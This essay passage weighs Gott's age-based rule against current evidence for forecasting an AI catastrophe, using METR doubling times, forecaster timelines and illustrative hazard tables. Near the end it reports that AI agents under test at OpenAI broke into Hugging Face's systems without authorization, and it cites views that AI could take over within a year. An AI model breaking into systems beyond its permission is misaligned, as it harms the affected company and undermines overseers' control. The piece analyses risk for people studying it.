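Even a perfect measurement of task length would be only indirect evidence about the date of a catastrophe. A catastrophe requires a system that can cause one, a reason for it to do so, and a failure of whatever was supposed to stop it. The doubling time measures how fast systems are improving, but not how much more they must improve to become dangerous. If the danger begins one doubling from now, it is 3.6 months away, and if it begins after ten doublings, it is three years away. Forty doublings would take 12 years and would turn a week-long task into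 one that takes a person longer than the age of the universe, so the measure must lose its meaning before then.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has the same difficulty dating a much more modest milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon this milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

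### Compute, capability and March 2028

*Training compute*, the computing power used to train a model, is one of the things Davidson counted instead of years. It measures what developers put into a model, and its growth depends largely on how much they can spend and how quickly chips improve. But models can improve faster even if this growth doesn't change. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself.

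Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of these claims on trust. If they are right, the time scales are getting shorter, and a forecast that extends an old trend in compute would give dates that are too late.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. By Epoch's count, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. At those rates, another 50 points would take 3.6 or 3.0 years. But nobody knows what score a system would need to cause a catastrophe, or whether higher scores bring a catastrophe closer. A more capable system might do more damage if it went wrong, but it might also help people find faults in other systems.

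OpenAI has also set a target of March 2028 for building an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that can do AI research largely by itself. Unlike the constitutional limit that made Clinton's departure easy to predict, this target does not require anything to end on that date. OpenAI could miss it, postpone it for safety reasons, or meet it without harming anyone. The date matters because an automated researcher could speed up all later AI development. OpenAI calls the process in which AI accelerates the development of future AI *recursive self-improvement*, and says its reports on this process do not mean it intends to pursue full self-improvement.

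### What forecasters expect

METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

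Other groups use other definitions and get later dates. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI in 2028 and the first general AI system in 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys both experts and people with outstanding forecasting records, had published much later dates. Its demanding definition of AGI requires the AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of their panel will agree that it does was 80%.

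| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or most likely date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
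| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions, and some may come from when people answered, since the last four rows predate METR's findings. But forecasters who share a definition and a method also change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for replacing software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

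Progress has been both slower and faster than the group expected. In 2025, the group published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's later report on Anthropic to mean that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

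All the dates in the table are for the arrival of some kind of AI. Forecasts of the catastrophe itself are rarer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The blogger thinks humanity could realistically lose control of its future during 2027, but probably won't. Neither forecast covers how long the period will last if that doesn't happen.

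### Is this ignorance after all?

A defender of Gott's rule could find support in this, because Caves's condition is about the time scales we can *identify*. If careful people give dates from next year to the middle of the century, change them every few months, and mostly decline to date the catastrophe, then perhaps AI has a time scale that nobody has identified. The defender could add that averaging over many possible time scales tends to hide each of them.

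An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Three forecasters each believe that the danger from AI is constant, but one puts the hazard at 1 in 10 per year, another at 1 in 100 and the last at 1 in 1,000. We trust them equally, so we average their forecasts:

| Chance of an end within | Hazard of 1 in 10 | Hazard of 1 in 100 | Hazard of 1 in 1,000 | Average | Gott's rule from 1956 |
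|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 63% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100 years | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 59% |
| 1,000 years | 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% | 93% |

Each forecaster assumes a definite time scale, and none of them would accept Gott's rule. Yet the average of their forecasts is within a percentage point of the rule's at 100 years and fairly close at 1,000. Someone who had no way to choose among forecasters who disagree this much could reasonably use Gott's rule for the next century.

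The forecasters' average chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 25%, twice Gott's figure, and 21 of those 25 percentage points come from the most worried forecaster. Without her estimate, the average would fall to about 5%. We can't tell from the age of AI research whether to trust her estimate. That depends on how she reached it and whether it fits what AI systems are doing now.

The real disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive is also narrower than the one in the example. The dates in the table span about 23 years. The people who gave them allow for later dates too, but few people who study AI seem to give as much weight to the period between 100 and 1,000 years from now as to the period between 10 and 100, as a scale-free prior would require. The defence is stronger for what happens after advanced AI arrives. With no record of other civilizations, a person could reasonably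 give similar weight to decades, centuries and millennia. But Gott's clock would then start when advanced AI arrives, so the figures counted from 1956 would not apply.

### A hazard that doubles

What matters most for the coming decades is whether the danger is rising, and how fast. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year now and doubles every two years. Adding it up over the next $x$ years gives

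$$P(\text{catastrophe within } x \text{ years}) \;=\; 1-\exp\!\left[-\,0.005\times\frac{2}{\ln 2}\,\big(2^{x/2}-1\big)\right].$$

Over five years, this rising hazard gives a 6.5% chance of catastrophe, almost the same as the 6.7% that Gott's rule gives when we count from 1956. Over ten years it gives 36%, compared with Gott's 12.5%, and over twenty years nearly 100%, compared with 22%. If the danger is growing like this, Gott's figures are far too low to serve as upper limits on the chance of a catastrophe.

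The two start out alike because their hazards happen to be similar at first. Gott's hazard is now 1.4% a year and slowly falls. The rising hazard starts lower, overtakes Gott's after about three years, and reaches 16% a year after ten years.

The doubling time matters as much as the starting figure. If the hazard doubles every two years, the chance of a catastrophe reaches one half after about 11 years. If it doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's task lengths, it would take two and a half years. But the hazard need not grow at the same rate as task lengths. It might grow more slowly because people take more care, or jump when systems acquire one particular skill.

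It might also stop growing. Suppose the hazard doubles every two years as before, but only for four years, by which time it has reached 2% a year. Better safeguards then either hold it at that level or halve it every two years:

| Chance of an end within | Gott's rule from 1956 | Hazard keeps doubling | Hazard levels off after four years | Hazard halves every two years after year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
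| 5 years | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 10 years | 12.5% | 36% | 15% | 9.0% |
| 20 years | 22% | nearly 100% | 30% | 9.6% |
| 100 years | 59% | nearly 100% | 86% | 9.6% |

If the hazard levels off, Gott's rule is roughly right for ten years and then underestimates the risk, because a steady 2% adds up. If the hazard falls fast enough, the rule overestimates the risk. The total chance of a catastrophe then never reaches 10%, and nearly all of it falls within the first ten years. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know which of the last three columns applies, but Gott's rule gives the same estimate for all three.

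We also won't learn which column we are in soon enough by waiting. All four columns give a 93% to 94% chance of getting through the next five years safely, so doing so would be almost no evidence for one column over another.

### Current information against age

In his 2000 paper, Caves wrote that data on how a government, play or magazine is doing now are "far more cogent" than its age combined with prior information about how long such things last. To predict whether a play will close, he would look at its balance sheet and attendance trends. For a magazine, he would check whether it is gaining or losing subscribers. He repeated the point in 2008 and added that observing a process is usually more useful than formulating a precise prior.

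Current information can also mislead. When Caves finished his paper in June 2008, the Chicago Cubs had the best record in North American baseball. He took this as a sign that their long wait for a championship might soon be over, but it lasted another eight years.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a balance sheet is evidence of how systems behave and how well people can control them. Some of it comes from safety evaluations, which test what models can do and whether they stay within their set limits, and some comes from incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorization. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident.

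The break-in is a reason to think the hazard is higher than previously thought. The extra safety work is a reason to hope the hazard will level off or fall, but that work may fail, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Gott's rule gave the same forecast the day before the break-in and the day after, because it depends only on the age of AI research, which was 70 years on both days.

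We can compare the two kinds of evidence using the invented hazards above. Suppose you think the danger is equally likely to keep doubling or to start falling after four years. Five more safe years would lower the probability of continued doubling from 50% to 49.8%. Now suppose that safety evaluations next year find serious failures of control, and that you think this result is five times as likely if the danger will keep doubling. The probability would rise from 50% to 83%. People will disagree about the factor of five, just as they disagree about what the Hugging Face incident means, but further tests could narrow that disagreement long before five years have passed.
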